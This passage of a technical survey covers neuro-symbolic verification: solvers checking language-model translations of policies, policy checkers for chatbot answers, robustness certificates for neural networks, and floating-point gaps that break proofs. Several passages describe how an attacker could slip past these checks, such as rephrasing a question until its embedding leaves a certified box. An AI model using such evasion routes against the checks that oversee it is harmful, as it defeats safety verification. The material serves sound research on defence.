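The solver can detect some translation errors. If the model leaves out a bracket, or writes Refund(x) in one formula and Refund(x, customer) in another, the solver reports an error. It can also find contradictions. If the model has correctly translated a second rule, that clearance items get no refund, the formulas imply that the kettle both does and does not qualify. The system must test for contradictions before it relies on any proof, because in classical logic a contradiction makes every statement provable. The test doesn't show which of the two rules is wrong.

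Without the second rule, the reversed rule contradicts nothing. Finding the mistake requires comparing the formula with the original sentence, which the solver can't do because it works only with the formulas.

### Logic problems with unfamiliar nouns

One hope is that this pipeline will make answers depend less on wording. A language model may answer a logic problem correctly because the statements resemble ones in its training data, whereas a solver treats "dog" and "teapot" alike. Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann (2025), in *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*, tested this on 81 problems. Earlier researchers had made a second version of each problem by replacing key nouns with implausible ones, without changing the logic or the right answer.

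The researchers ran five language models in several ways. In the table, "direct" means the model gives only the answer, and "step by step" means it writes out its reasoning first. The last column shows LINC, a method in which the model translates the problem into logic and a solver called Prover9 decides the answer. Each method took a majority vote over ten outputs per problem. Accuracy on the original problems comes before the slash, and accuracy on the altered ones comes after it.

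| Model | Direct | Step by step | With solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 0.3 7B | 85.2% / 44.4% | 87.7% / 61.7% | 60.5% / 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4% / 48.1% | 92.6% / 72.8% | 60.5% / 55.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.0% / 65.4% | 87.7% / 86.4% | 66.7% / 66.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90.1% / 72.8% | 92.6% / 90.1% | 69.1% / 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 92.6% / 81.5% | 88.9% / 90.1% | 70.4% / 74.1% |

Accuracy changed by at most five percentage points with the solver, but fell by 11 to 41 points when the models answered directly. With step-by-step reasoning, it fell by 20 points or more for two of the models and hardly changed for the other three.

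But the solver-backed systems were also less accurate on the original problems, so their small drop in accuracy doesn't show that they are reliable. A program that answered "true" to every problem would show no drop at all. All five models were more accurate on the altered problems when they reasoned step by step than when they used the solver, even Mistral, whose step-by-step accuracy fell by 26 points. With the solver, the systems got between 26% and 44% of the altered problems wrong, and that error rate is what matters to anyone relying on the answers.

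The evidence for stability is also limited. With 81 problems, each problem is worth 1.2 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a moderate loss. Nobody searched, as an attacker would, for nouns that confuse the translator. The models are small and now old, and better ones presumably make fewer translation mistakes.

### Where the accuracy goes

Bansal and colleagues found that in many of its wrong answers, the solver returned "uncertain" even though the premises settled the question. A model may write Dog in one formula and CuteDog in another. A reader knows that a cute dog is a dog, but the solver treats these as unrelated symbols and cannot connect the two formulas.

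If the translation leaves out a whole premise, the solver can miss valid conclusions, but in classical logic it can't prove any new ones. Leaving out a condition inside a rule is riskier because it can make new conclusions provable. For example, if the model translates "unopened items bought within 30 days get a refund" without the 30 days, the solver will prove refunds that the shop does not owe.

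On a larger set of 204 problems, with ten translations of each, the solver could not process 341 of the 2,040 translations (17%). In preliminary tests, showing the model the error message and letting it try again produced more translations that the solver could run. But accuracy fell because more of them had the wrong meaning, which the solver cannot detect.

Asking the model to explain each formula before writing it raised accuracy on the 204 problems by 1 to 10 points, depending on the model. Step-by-step reasoning without a solver was still more accurate for every model.

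### Reports that are only partly logical

Much professional writing cannot be expressed in logical formulas, so Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, translate only part of the text. Their system, HAIMEDA, helps a German expert witness write reports for courts and insurers on damaged medical devices.

Before the language model writes anything, symbolic rules check the structured input. One rule requires the device's category, plus either its type and serial number or the party involved and a description of the damage. If the input fails this rule, the system does not generate the text.

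After the model has written a section, the system compares it with the source material. It checks dates, numbers and identifiers with patterns that treat 2024-11-03 and 03.11.2024 as the same date. It checks free text with a combination of five similarity measures, some based on shared words and others on a neural network's representation of meaning. The researchers tested each part 100 times on reports in which they had replaced values, inserted plausible falsehoods or removed information.

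| What the system checks | Invented content detected | Missing content detected |
|---|---|---|
| Required input | not applicable | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | 83% | 90% |
| Key phrases | 76% | 90% |
| Whole statements | 72% | 65% |

Only the check on required input is close to a guarantee, and it checks that the information is present, not that it is true. Comparing two dates is exact, but the system first has to find them in the text, and its patterns may miss some formats.

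Statements are harder because a false one can closely resemble a true one. "The housing cracked before delivery" and "the housing cracked after delivery" differ by one word, but which one is true may determine who pays. An attacker trying to insert a falsehood would choose one like this.

The results table gives no false-alarm rate, so we cannot tell how much correct text the system flagged. The study covers one field and one expert, who still has to sign every report. In a comparison of three reports written with HAIMEDA and three written without it, the system cut total working time by 30%, but the final review took twice as long.

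### A robot with a faulty description of the room

Scenes also have to be translated into logic. In *Cross-Domain Demo-to-Code via Neurosymbolic Counterfactual Reasoning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a robot learns a task from a video and has to carry it out in a different setting. A vision-language model, which processes pictures as well as text, describes each scene as a *scene graph*, a list of relations such as "the apple is on the floor" and "the top drawer is closed". The model also writes down what must be true before each action and what the action changes.

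A symbolic program then checks the conditions for each action in the plan. For example, the robot can drop an orange into a box only if the lid is not closed. If the scene graph lists the lid as closed, the program reports the violated condition. The model then proposes a new action, such as opening the lid, and the program checks that too. The success rate fell from 68% to 50% without the check on newly proposed actions, and to 34% without the initial check that the model's actions fit the scenes in the video.

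The researchers also damaged the scene graphs on purpose.

| Scene graphs | Tasks completed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 65% | 7.6 points |
| A tenth of the relations removed | 55% | 8.0 points |
| A tenth of false relations added | 60% | 7.8 points |

The test is too small to support Kim and colleagues' claim that this performance is stable. The percentages and errors fit 40 tasks, of which the robot completed 26, 22 and 24. If the runs were independent, the 10-point loss from missing relations has a 95% margin of error of about 22 points, so the true effect could be a loss of 30 points or no loss.

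The researchers explain that damage often makes an action's conditions appear to fail, and the system then repairs the plan as it would for a real difference between the two settings. This works only if the damage makes a condition appear to fail. Suppose the scene graph omits the fact that the lid is closed. Planning programs usually treat a missing relation as false, so the condition "the lid is not closed" appears to hold. The program approves the action, and the orange lands on the lid.

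Random damage will rarely affect the one relation that matters, just as random noise rarely moves an input directly towards a decision boundary. An attacker who can hide the lid's position from the camera would target that relation. The models also miss many relations without any attacker. On real scenes, 97% of the relations GPT-5 reported were correct, but it reported only 71% of those present, so it missed almost three times the share that the researchers removed.

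### Comparing two translations

A mistranslation may show up as a disagreement between two translations of the same text. *SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to find faulty steps in a language model's written reasoning. It translates each step once directly and once after the model has restated it more strictly to expose hidden assumptions, then compares the two. If an apparent logical error disappears after a small rewording that fits the text, the system attributes the error to the translation rather than the reasoning.

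For each step that passes this audit, a solver looks for a case in which everything established so far is true but the new claim is false. If there is no such case, the step is valid.

Repeated auditing raised the share of translations that passed from 53.4% to 81.4%. Cui and colleagues define translation errors as failures of syntax, which a solver would have reported anyway. These errors fell from 20.1% to nearly zero, and programs that failed to run fell from 5.5% to under 1%. By subtraction, the remaining failures, which concern the logic itself, fell only from about 21% to about 18%. None of these figures include translations that pass with the wrong meaning.

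On 240 cases checked by people, the full system had an F1 score of 70.7 out of 100 for telling sound reasoning from faulty reasoning. F1 penalises both missed errors and false alarms. The system scored higher than the alternatives in the study, including a panel of language models acting as judges. It still makes many mistakes, and because one model writes both translations, it may misread a sentence the same way in both.

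*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes ARc, a commercial Amazon service that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's policy. Language models produce three translations of each question and answer, each a claim of the form "if these facts hold, this follows". A solver compares the claims by meaning, so two translations can agree even if they use different formulas. By default, ARc approves an answer only if all three translations agree and the claim follows from the policy.

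The researchers tested it on 563 questions and answers about published documents, three times each, for 1,689 decisions.

| Measure | One translation | Three that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| False approvals | 27 | 10 |
| Share of approvals that were false | 7.8% | 5.6% |
| Share of correct answers approved | 28.0% | 14.9% |

The reported "soundness" of 99.4% is the measured share of all decisions that were not false approvals, not soundness in the logical sense. A system that rejected everything would score 100%. ARc comes fairly close to rejecting everything here, since it withholds approval from about 85% of the correct answers.

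A rejected answer can go back to the chatbot with the solver's explanation. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers that ARc approved from 9% to 46%. But each revision is also another chance for a wrong answer to be approved. In a separate test with up to ten revisions, ARc approved an answer to one of 14 questions that could not be answered from the source text.

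### Checking the policy once

Translating a question three times does not help if the policy is wrong in the formal model. With the reversed refund rule, all three translations can record the kettle as unopened, and the solver will still prove that the customer gets a refund. ARc therefore translates the policy separately, so that people can correct the translation before any customer asks a question.

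The reviewers can read each rule as a plain "if ... then" sentence. Anyone who knows the shop would probably object to "if the item is unopened, the customer gets a refund". The system also lists unused variables and contradictory rules, and a solver generates example cases for the reviewers to judge.

In a case study of Ryanair's refund policy, the automatic translation contained one rule that gave no refund to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, and another that gave a refund to passengers who were denied boarding. The translation had missed that the second rule was an exception to the first. For a question about a passenger denied boarding on such a flight, the two rules contradicted each other, and the solver reported both. As with the clearance kettle, the solver could expose the error only because another rule contradicted it.

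| Ryanair test, 62 cases | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| False approvals among 18 wrong answers | 2 | 0 |
| Correct answers approved, out of 44 | 11 (25%) | 20 (45.5%) |

The review took several hours and, unlike requiring three translations to agree, improved both figures. However, with no false approvals in 18 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 15%, and the reviewers set aside only about a third of the test cases while revising the rules.

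People also had to settle questions that translating the policy could not resolve. For example, passengers may be entitled to a refund after a five-hour delay, but the policy doesn't specify whether this applies if they travelled anyway. Carefully reviewing the policy also doesn't prevent errors with the customer's question, which language models still translate anew each time.

### Searching for disagreements

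Reviewers may overlook an error that only an unusual case would reveal. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) uses language models to search for such cases. It turns a policy into a program that uses small language models to answer narrow questions and ordinary code to combine the answers. For example, under one policy, a support agent must transfer a customer who has raised the same unresolved request three times. A small model judges whether two messages make the same request, and the code counts the requests.

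A stronger model then compares the program with the policy and writes inputs on which they are likely to disagree. In the refund example, it might write the clearance kettle case. A "teacher" model labels each new case from the full policy without seeing the intended label, and the case counts only if the two labels match. The system revises the program and repeats the process for up to eight rounds.

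| Task | Accuracy without the search | Accuracy with the search |
|---|---|---|
| Audit a critic of fitness advice | 78.3% | 83.9% |
| Decide when to pass on a customer | 81.6% | 81.5% |
| Check an agent's research plan | 81.3% | 86.5% |
| Identify the items a user means | 74.4% | 78.2% |

The search added about four to six points on three tasks and nothing on the fourth. Most of the system's advantage comes from splitting the policy into smaller questions. When the same small model applied each whole policy at once, it scored between 38% and 60%.

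Even with the search, the programs gave wrong answers in roughly 14% to 22% of cases. The search can find a reversed rule if it generates a case that exposes the error, but it cannot show that no such case remains. Mazza and Levi note that correctness depends on the teacher's reading of the policy, and that verifying such programs is still an open problem. If the teacher and the model that writes the cases both misread "unless", their labels will match and the revision will build the mistake into the program.

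The search also looks for gaps between the program and the policy, not for messages written to trick the small models. A customer could keep the count below three by rewording the same complaint so that it looks new each time. The code would then apply the rule correctly, but to an incorrect count.

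## What does a proof over a set of perturbed inputs establish?

A search such as the one in *SCOPE* cannot rule out further errors, but a formal proof about a neural network sometimes can, if someone has stated exactly which inputs the proof must cover.

The usual perturbation set contains every input within a distance ε of a given one. For a picture, this normally means that an attacker may change all the pixels at once, each by up to ε. A classifier gives every class a score and picks the class with the highest. Its *margin* is the score of the right class minus the highest score of any other class, so the answer stays right as long as the margin is positive. A certificate for the picture x is a proof that

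margin(x′) > 0 for every x′ within ε of x.

An attack such as PGD can refute this claim but cannot prove it. A verifier calculates a lower bound on the margin over the whole set. If this bound is positive and the calculation is free of errors, no attack within the limit can succeed.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network that receives the inputs x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0.5 and computes

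h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

margin = h₁ − h₂ + 0.3

ReLU, a very common step in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Here h₁ and h₂ are both 0.5, so the margin is 0.3 and the answer is right.

Now let each input change by up to ε = 0.1, so that x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. The simplest method, *interval bound propagation*, calculates a range for each quantity in the network from the ranges before it. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0.3 and 0.7. These ranges give the margin a lower bound of 0.3 − 0.7 + 0.3 = −0.1 and an upper bound of 0.7 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.7. Because the lower bound is negative, the calculation doesn't prove that the margin stays positive.

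The range is too wide because the method treats h₁ and h₂ as unrelated. No single input can produce both h₁ = 0.3 and h₂ = 0.7, since the first requires x₁ = 0.9 and the second requires x₁ = 1.1.

A better method keeps the formulas. Everywhere in this set, x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1 are positive, so ReLU changes nothing and

margin = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.3 = 1.3 − 2x₂.

The first input cancels out. As x₂ rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the margin falls from 0.5 to 0.1. It stays positive over the whole range, which is a certificate for ε = 0.1.

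At ε = 0.2, x₂ can reach 0.7 and the same formula gives the range [−0.1, 0.7]. Plain intervals gave the same range for the smaller set, but here the input (1.0, 0.7) actually reaches the lower end. It gives h₁ = 0.3, h₂ = 0.7 and a margin of −0.1, so it is a counterexample. The network is robust for every ε below 0.15. A failed proof can therefore mean that an attack exists or only that the method was too imprecise.

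### Splitting into cases

The formula was simple because neither ReLU could switch between passing its input on and returning 0. Around the input (0.84, 0.44) with ε = 0.2, the second ReLU can switch. It receives x₁ + x₂ − 1, which ranges from −0.12 to 0.68, so it returns 0 for some perturbed inputs and a positive number for others. The first ReLU still never receives a negative number.

Verifiers usually enclose such an undecided ReLU between straight lines. The lowest straight line that stays above it here gives

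h₂ ≤ 0.85(x₁ + x₂ − 0.88).

With this bound in place of h₂, the margin cannot fall below −0.04. That is much better than the −0.38 from plain intervals but still no proof. The verifier then splits the set in two:

| Case | Formula for the margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Second ReLU off (x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1) | x₁ − x₂ + 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Second ReLU on (x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1) | 1.3 − 2x₂ | 0.02 |

Both bounds are positive and the two cases cover every input in the set, so the network is robust on that set too. *Branch and bound* repeats this procedure, calculating bounds, setting aside the cases they settle and splitting the others again.

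With 30 undecided ReLUs, there can be over a billion combinations of on and off to check. Good bounds settle many of them at once, but no known method is fast on every network. Verification is *NP-hard*, which means that a program that solved every instance quickly could do the same for a large family of famously difficult problems.

One of these problems is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". If a, b and c are 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

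1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. A network can therefore add up all the conditions, and asking whether its output can reach a certain value is the same as asking whether the whole list has a solution. A set of such networks, built from random lists with up to 100 variables, is among the tests in the yearly competition for verifiers. Several tools solved all 100 of them in 2026, so NP-hardness does not make every instance slow.

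### What the tools can solve

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the competition's results. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound and runs on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 problems (94%), 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample.

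The table gives the winner's results for some of the networks. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image generator joined to a checking network | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
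| Image classifier, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign networks with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters in a network doesn't reliably predict how hard its properties are to prove. VGG16 is the largest network in the table, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, some of which allow changes to only a single pixel. The transformers are about two thousand times smaller, but they contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than ReLU. Another test in the competition deliberately makes a property harder to prove by rewriting the network so that it computes the same outputs with more undecided ReLUs.

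The transformers also had to be cut down to two or three layers, and they classify only about 60% of unaltered pictures correctly. The tool ranked tenth overall reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. That result deserves caution, because the proposers had already removed most of the pictures with known attacks, and the organisers cannot show that a proof is false without a counterexample.

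None of these rates applies to randomly chosen images. For several image benchmarks, the proposers excluded images that a basic method can certify, to make the competition harder. Tools without branch and bound find relatively few proofs. A deliberately simple entry that used only PGD and linear bounds found 544 in the main track, though its lower count is partly due to running without a GPU.

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, gives figures closer to what a user wants to know. He trained image classifiers with a method designed to make certificates easier to find, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image.

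| Pictures and largest change per pixel | Correct without attack | Correct and certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The attacks on *NeuroShield* were also limited to 8/255. At that limit, the certified network gets only 57% of ordinary pictures right, and an attack exists for at least a third of those. However, a stronger attack within the same limit cannot lower its certified accuracy of 35.5%, whereas accuracy measured under PGD can fall if someone finds a better attack.

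Kaulen also trained a wider network for the smaller CIFAR-10 limit. It classified more unaltered pictures correctly (85.4%), but the verifier certified fewer pictures (60.3%) and left 14.3% undecided. The wider network may be just as robust, but there are fewer proofs of its robustness.

### Carrying the bounds through the rules

A certificate for the network alone does not cover the rules that a neuro-symbolic system applies to the network's outputs. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas et al., 2025) extends certification to those rules for systems that reason with probabilities, as DeepProbLog does. The method compiles the rules into a circuit that only adds, subtracts and multiplies, so a verifier can treat the circuit as a few more layers of the network.

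Their driving example has two networks that look at the same dashcam picture. One estimates the probability r of a red light and c of a car in front. The other gives a probability b to braking and a to accelerating, where a + b = 1. The rules require the car to brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and otherwise leave the choice open. The probability that the rules hold is therefore

P = b + a(1 − r)(1 − c),

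because they hold whenever the car brakes, and also when it accelerates with nothing in the way.

Suppose that, for every allowed change to the picture, r stays between 0.1 and 0.2, c between 0.1 and 0.3, b between 0.2 and 0.4, and a between 0.6 and 0.8. Interval arithmetic gives

lowest P = 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.536

highest P = 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.048.

The calculation gives an impossible probability above 1 because it allows b to be 0.4 while a is 0.8, just as the small network's intervals allowed x₁ to be 0.9 and 1.1 at once. With a = 1 − b, the true range for these bounds is 0.648 to 0.886. But the crude calculation's lower bound is also above 0.5, the threshold Manginas and colleagues use, so it is enough for a certificate.

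#### How hard the exact calculation is

In larger circuits, a variable can appear many times and the intervals can become much too wide. Exact bounds take a lot of computation. P changes linearly with each probability when the others stay fixed, so its extremes occur where every probability is at one end of its range. With n probabilities, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations to check. Five handwritten digits with ten probabilities each give 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion.

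The task is harder still if nobody has compiled the rules. For each combination, the program must then add up the probabilities of all the situations in which the rules hold, which is a very hard counting problem. Manginas and colleagues classify the whole task as NP^#P-hard, where NP stands for the search and #P for the counting inside it. Compiling the rules does the counting work once, in advance, and leaves only the search. The paper supports this classification with an outline more than a full proof. A search can look at the ends of the ranges because the extremes lie there, but this doesn't by itself rule out a faster method.

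#### Adding digits

To measure how much the crude bounds lose, the researchers tested two methods on sums of two to six handwritten digits. A network that recognises 98% of single digits supplied the concepts. Both methods used intervals for the network, but one also used intervals for the rules, while the other used an exact solver. The table shows the share of sums that each method could certify when every pixel may change by up to 0.001.

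| Digits in the sum | Intervals throughout | Exact solver for the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60% | 90.60% |
| 3 | 86.11% | 86.17% |
| 4 | 81.21% | 81.33% |
| 5 | 76.67% | 78.31% |

The crude method is far faster than the method with the exact solver and performs almost as well until the sum has five digits. With a limit of 0.01 and five or six digits, the method with the exact solver certified no sums in 72 hours. Marabou, an exact verifier, took an average of 314 seconds per picture to check the digit network alone.

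Certified sums become rarer as digits are added because misreading a digit changes the answer, so a sum is robust about as often as all its digits are. The decline has little to do with the verification method. If a single digit is certifiable with probability 95.2%, all the digits in a sum of two, three, four or five digits are certifiable with probabilities of 90.6%, 86.3%, 82.1% and 78.2% respectively, close to the last column of the table.

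#### Dashcam pictures

In their second experiment, Manginas and colleagues applied the driving rules to real dashcam footage. They trained the two networks on 80% of 3,143 selected frames and tested them on the rest, where they reached accuracies of 97.2% and 96.3%. Checking a frame took about 0.09 seconds. The table gives the share of test frames that the method certified.

 

| Largest change per pixel | Frames certified |
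|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one step of brightness in an ordinary digital picture is 1/255, or about 0.004. The proofs start to fail when the allowed change to each pixel is still well below one step. The networks may be harder to fool than this suggests, because interval bounds widen with every layer and Manginas and colleagues trained the networks in the ordinary way. They expect tighter bounds, and training that makes networks easier to certify, to considerably extend the range of perturbations that the proofs cover.

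The property would still be rather weak over a wider range. Suppose an attacker hides a red light so well that one network reports a clear road and the other accelerates the car. Then r and c are 0, a is 1, and the formula gives P = 1, so the rules are fully satisfied even though the car drives through the light. The certificate establishes that the two networks' outputs remain consistent with each other, but both depend on the same picture.

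### Controllers checked over whole ranges

All the dashcam certificates cover the surroundings of particular frames. A controller with few inputs allows something more ambitious. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, examined networks that learned by trial and error to manage computer systems, and asked whether they behave steadily over an entire operating range. If π(x) is the controller's decision in state x, the claim is that

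|π(x) − π(x + s)| < d

for every state x in the range and every disturbance s that changes each input by at most ε. The verifier compares two copies of the same network, one that receives x and one that receives x + s. Neither state is fixed in advance.

The controllers choose the option with the highest score, which makes verification awkward when the winning option is not known in advance. The researchers therefore list every forbidden pair of decisions and check each pair separately. A controller with 30 possible allocations, where a difference of 16 or more counts as a violation, has 210 such pairs. If the verifiers can rule out all of them, the claim holds for the whole range of inputs.

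One of the controllers, CMARS, divides radio capacity among groups of users on a mobile network. It has 19 inputs and, in its smaller 30-option version, only about 2,700 parameters. The verifiers looked for violations with ε = 0.01, where all inputs range from 0 to 1. In one counterexample, a change of 0.001 moved the allocation from 3 units to 29 while the mobile network had few devices and little traffic. In another version with 15 options, a small change cut an allocation from 9 units to 1 while many devices were active and service had recently fallen below the agreed level.

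Random tests could easily miss such states, and an attacker who can slightly change a few measurements could exploit them. But a counterexample found this way is a pair of inputs, and Zangooei and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not show that a real network ever reaches them. An engineer who considers a state impossible can exclude it from the range and run the check again.

#### How much of the range the proofs cover

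Another controller, Pensieve, chooses among six quality levels for streamed video. The verifiers often reached the time limit of 10 minutes per pair when checking it. They resolved most pairs when each input stayed within the middle 60% or 80% of its range, but left many unresolved when inputs could vary over the full range.

These percentages apply to each input separately, so the share of input combinations covered is much smaller. Pensieve has 25 inputs, six of which only give the available quality levels and stay fixed in the tests. If each of the other 19 can vary over the middle 80% of its range, the proof covers 0.8¹⁹, or about 1.4%, of the possible combinations. At 60%, it covers about 0.006%. Many of the excluded combinations may never occur in practice, but faults and attacks tend to produce extreme readings.

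A smaller network was easier to check. Two versions of Pensieve, with about 103,000 and 27,000 parameters, earned nearly the same reward in training, but the smaller one left about 45% fewer pairs undecided for one of the properties. The choice of verifier also mattered, since about 60% of the pairs settled for the larger network on that property were settled by only one of the two verifiers. Further training was not a safe remedy, because some pairs that a verifier had ruled out at one stage became possible later.

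Steadiness is also weak evidence that a decision is good. Zangooei and colleagues point out that a controller which ignores its inputs and always makes the same choice passes every test of this kind.

### When a network is part of the specification

A small change to every pixel is easy to write as a formula, but many requirements are hard to express this way. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) gives the example of a rule that a car must slow down when a stop sign appears. Writing this rule in terms of pixels would require a description of every stop sign from every angle and in every position, and that description would be enough to recognise the signs without a neural network.

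Their solution is to put a second network into the rule. If f controls the car and g recognises stop signs, the specification becomes

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

A verifier can then analyse both networks together to look for a picture that g accepts but for which f does something else. Xie and colleagues built a prototype on Marabou and tried it on networks for traffic signs and handwritten digits.

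The proof now depends on g. If g classifies a red balloon as a stop sign, the verifier may report a failure because f does not brake for the balloon. An engineer can look at the picture and see what went wrong. It is harder to notice when g fails to detect a sign half covered by a branch, because the rule then does not apply to that picture and f can accelerate without violating the specification.

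Both networks may also overlook the same sign for the same reason. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training g on different data, preferably with a different design, and suggest that regulators or testing bodies could supply such networks. Training g this way makes shared mistakes less likely but does not rule them out, and an attacker who can choose the picture would look for them.

### Snow, fog and moving cameras

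A network can also define the perturbation set. Snow on a road sign may change thousands of pixels by large amounts, but only in certain patterns. A box that allowed every pixel to change that much would contain pictures of almost anything, and no classifier could pass. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, use a generative model, a network trained to draw altered versions of a picture, to describe the changes instead. The perturbation set for a picture x is

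S(x) = {G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ}.

Here G generates the altered image, and z is a short list of numbers that controls the alteration, such as the amount of snow. The networks μ and σ adjust the starting point and scale to the image, and δ limits how far z can vary. The verifier joins G to the classifier and checks that the classification stays correct for every allowed z.

This requires bounds for the generator as well. Generators often end in an S-shaped function, which is harder to enclose tightly with straight lines than a ReLU is. Wu and colleagues begin with a rough enclosure. If it produces a counterexample, they test that input on the real networks. If the counterexample is false, they tighten the enclosure around that point and try again.

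The researchers write that the guarantee is only as good as the generator. They cite a theorem under which a well-trained generator can, with high probability, produce a picture within a small distance β of a real altered one. Since the two pictures may still differ, a proof about the generated picture covers the real one only if the set also includes everything within β of the generator's output.

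A failed proof is also easier to learn from than a successful one. An engineer can inspect the counterexample and decide whether the classifier misclassified a plausible image or the generator produced an impossible one. A successful proof provides no image to inspect, so engineers may not notice if the generator never learned to produce certain conditions, such as heavy snow.

The 2026 competition included a test of this kind, in which a generator slants handwritten digits. α,β-CROWN and several other tools settled all 72 problems, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for 8. The networks have 792 inputs, but the 784 pixels of the digit picture are fixed, so presumably only eight inputs vary. That would make the search far smaller than one over a box around all the pixels.

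Another test uses geometry rather than a trained generator. A dense three-dimensional model of a room shows how a camera's view changes when the camera moves or turns slightly, and the verifier receives the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the movement. These ranges define a box that contains all those views, along with many impossible images, so a proof for the box covers the movement if the model of the room is accurate. The best tools proved 93 of the 100 properties and refuted 6. However, the movements are tiny, and Ladner and colleagues give 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees as examples.

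### Boxes around sentences

Text can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can, and replacing one letter can leave a sentence's meaning intact or reverse it. Marco Casadio, Komendantskaya and two colleagues proposed a competition test called safeNLP that defines the perturbation set from examples instead. One of its two networks recognises when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, a question that EU law requires the chatbot to answer honestly. The other recognises medical questions that call for caution.

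For each sentence, the researchers produced variants with the same meaning by changing letters and words and by asking a language model to rephrase it. An existing language model turned every variant into an *embedding*, here a list of 30 numbers that represents its meaning. The perturbation set is the smallest box that contains all these lists. The verifier must show that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in that box.

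With two numbers instead of 30, three variants of a sentence might lie at (0.2, 0.5), (0.4, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.6). The box runs from 0.2 to 0.4 in one dimension and from 0.3 to 0.6 in the other. It contains infinitely many points, but a fourth variant at (0.45, 0.4) lies just outside.

The winner settled all 1,080 boxes. It proved that the classifier was correct everywhere in 418 of them, and in each of the other 662 it found a point that the classifier got wrong. Most boxes failed even though the classifiers have only about 4,000 parameters each and had been trained on attacks within such boxes. The misclassified points need not correspond to any sentence a person could write, so these failures may overstate the danger.

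Each proof covers the classifier but not the language model that produces the embedding. It covers a new wording only if its embedding lands in the box, and the box depends on which variants the researchers generated. Someone who wants a chatbot to miss the question can keep rephrasing it until the embedding falls outside the box, where the proof no longer applies.

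## Does the proof still hold when the system is in use?

A proof can also fail for an input inside the box. Most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds nearly every result.

### A sum that depends on the computer

Most networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. These can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but just above that they skip the odd ones. When a computer adds 1 to 16,777,216, it normally rounds the result back to 16,777,216. The order of a three-number sum therefore matters:

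(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

With 64-bit numbers, both orders give 1, and the problem starts only at 2⁵³.

Engineers rarely choose the order of operations themselves. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) explains that computers split long sums among many processors, and that the software may pick a different algorithm from one run to the next. The standard file format for networks, ONNX, doesn't record the order, so a verifier can't determine it from the file.

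Well-designed verifiers allow for their own rounding by rounding each lower bound down and each upper bound up, so that the range always contains the exact value. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that this range can still miss the value that the deployed machine calculates. If a verifier calculates the sum above in the second order, it never rounds and proves that the result is exactly 1. That is true for real numbers but false on a machine that uses the first order. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because it would also give 1.

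To test whether this matters in practice, the researchers altered a network that recognises handwritten digits so that it worked normally on some computers and failed on others. One version classified 98.11% of the test digits correctly with 64-bit numbers but only 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. Another, running on a graphics card with the PyTorch library, scored 98.11% when it processed ten pictures at a time but 0.11% when it processed one at a time.

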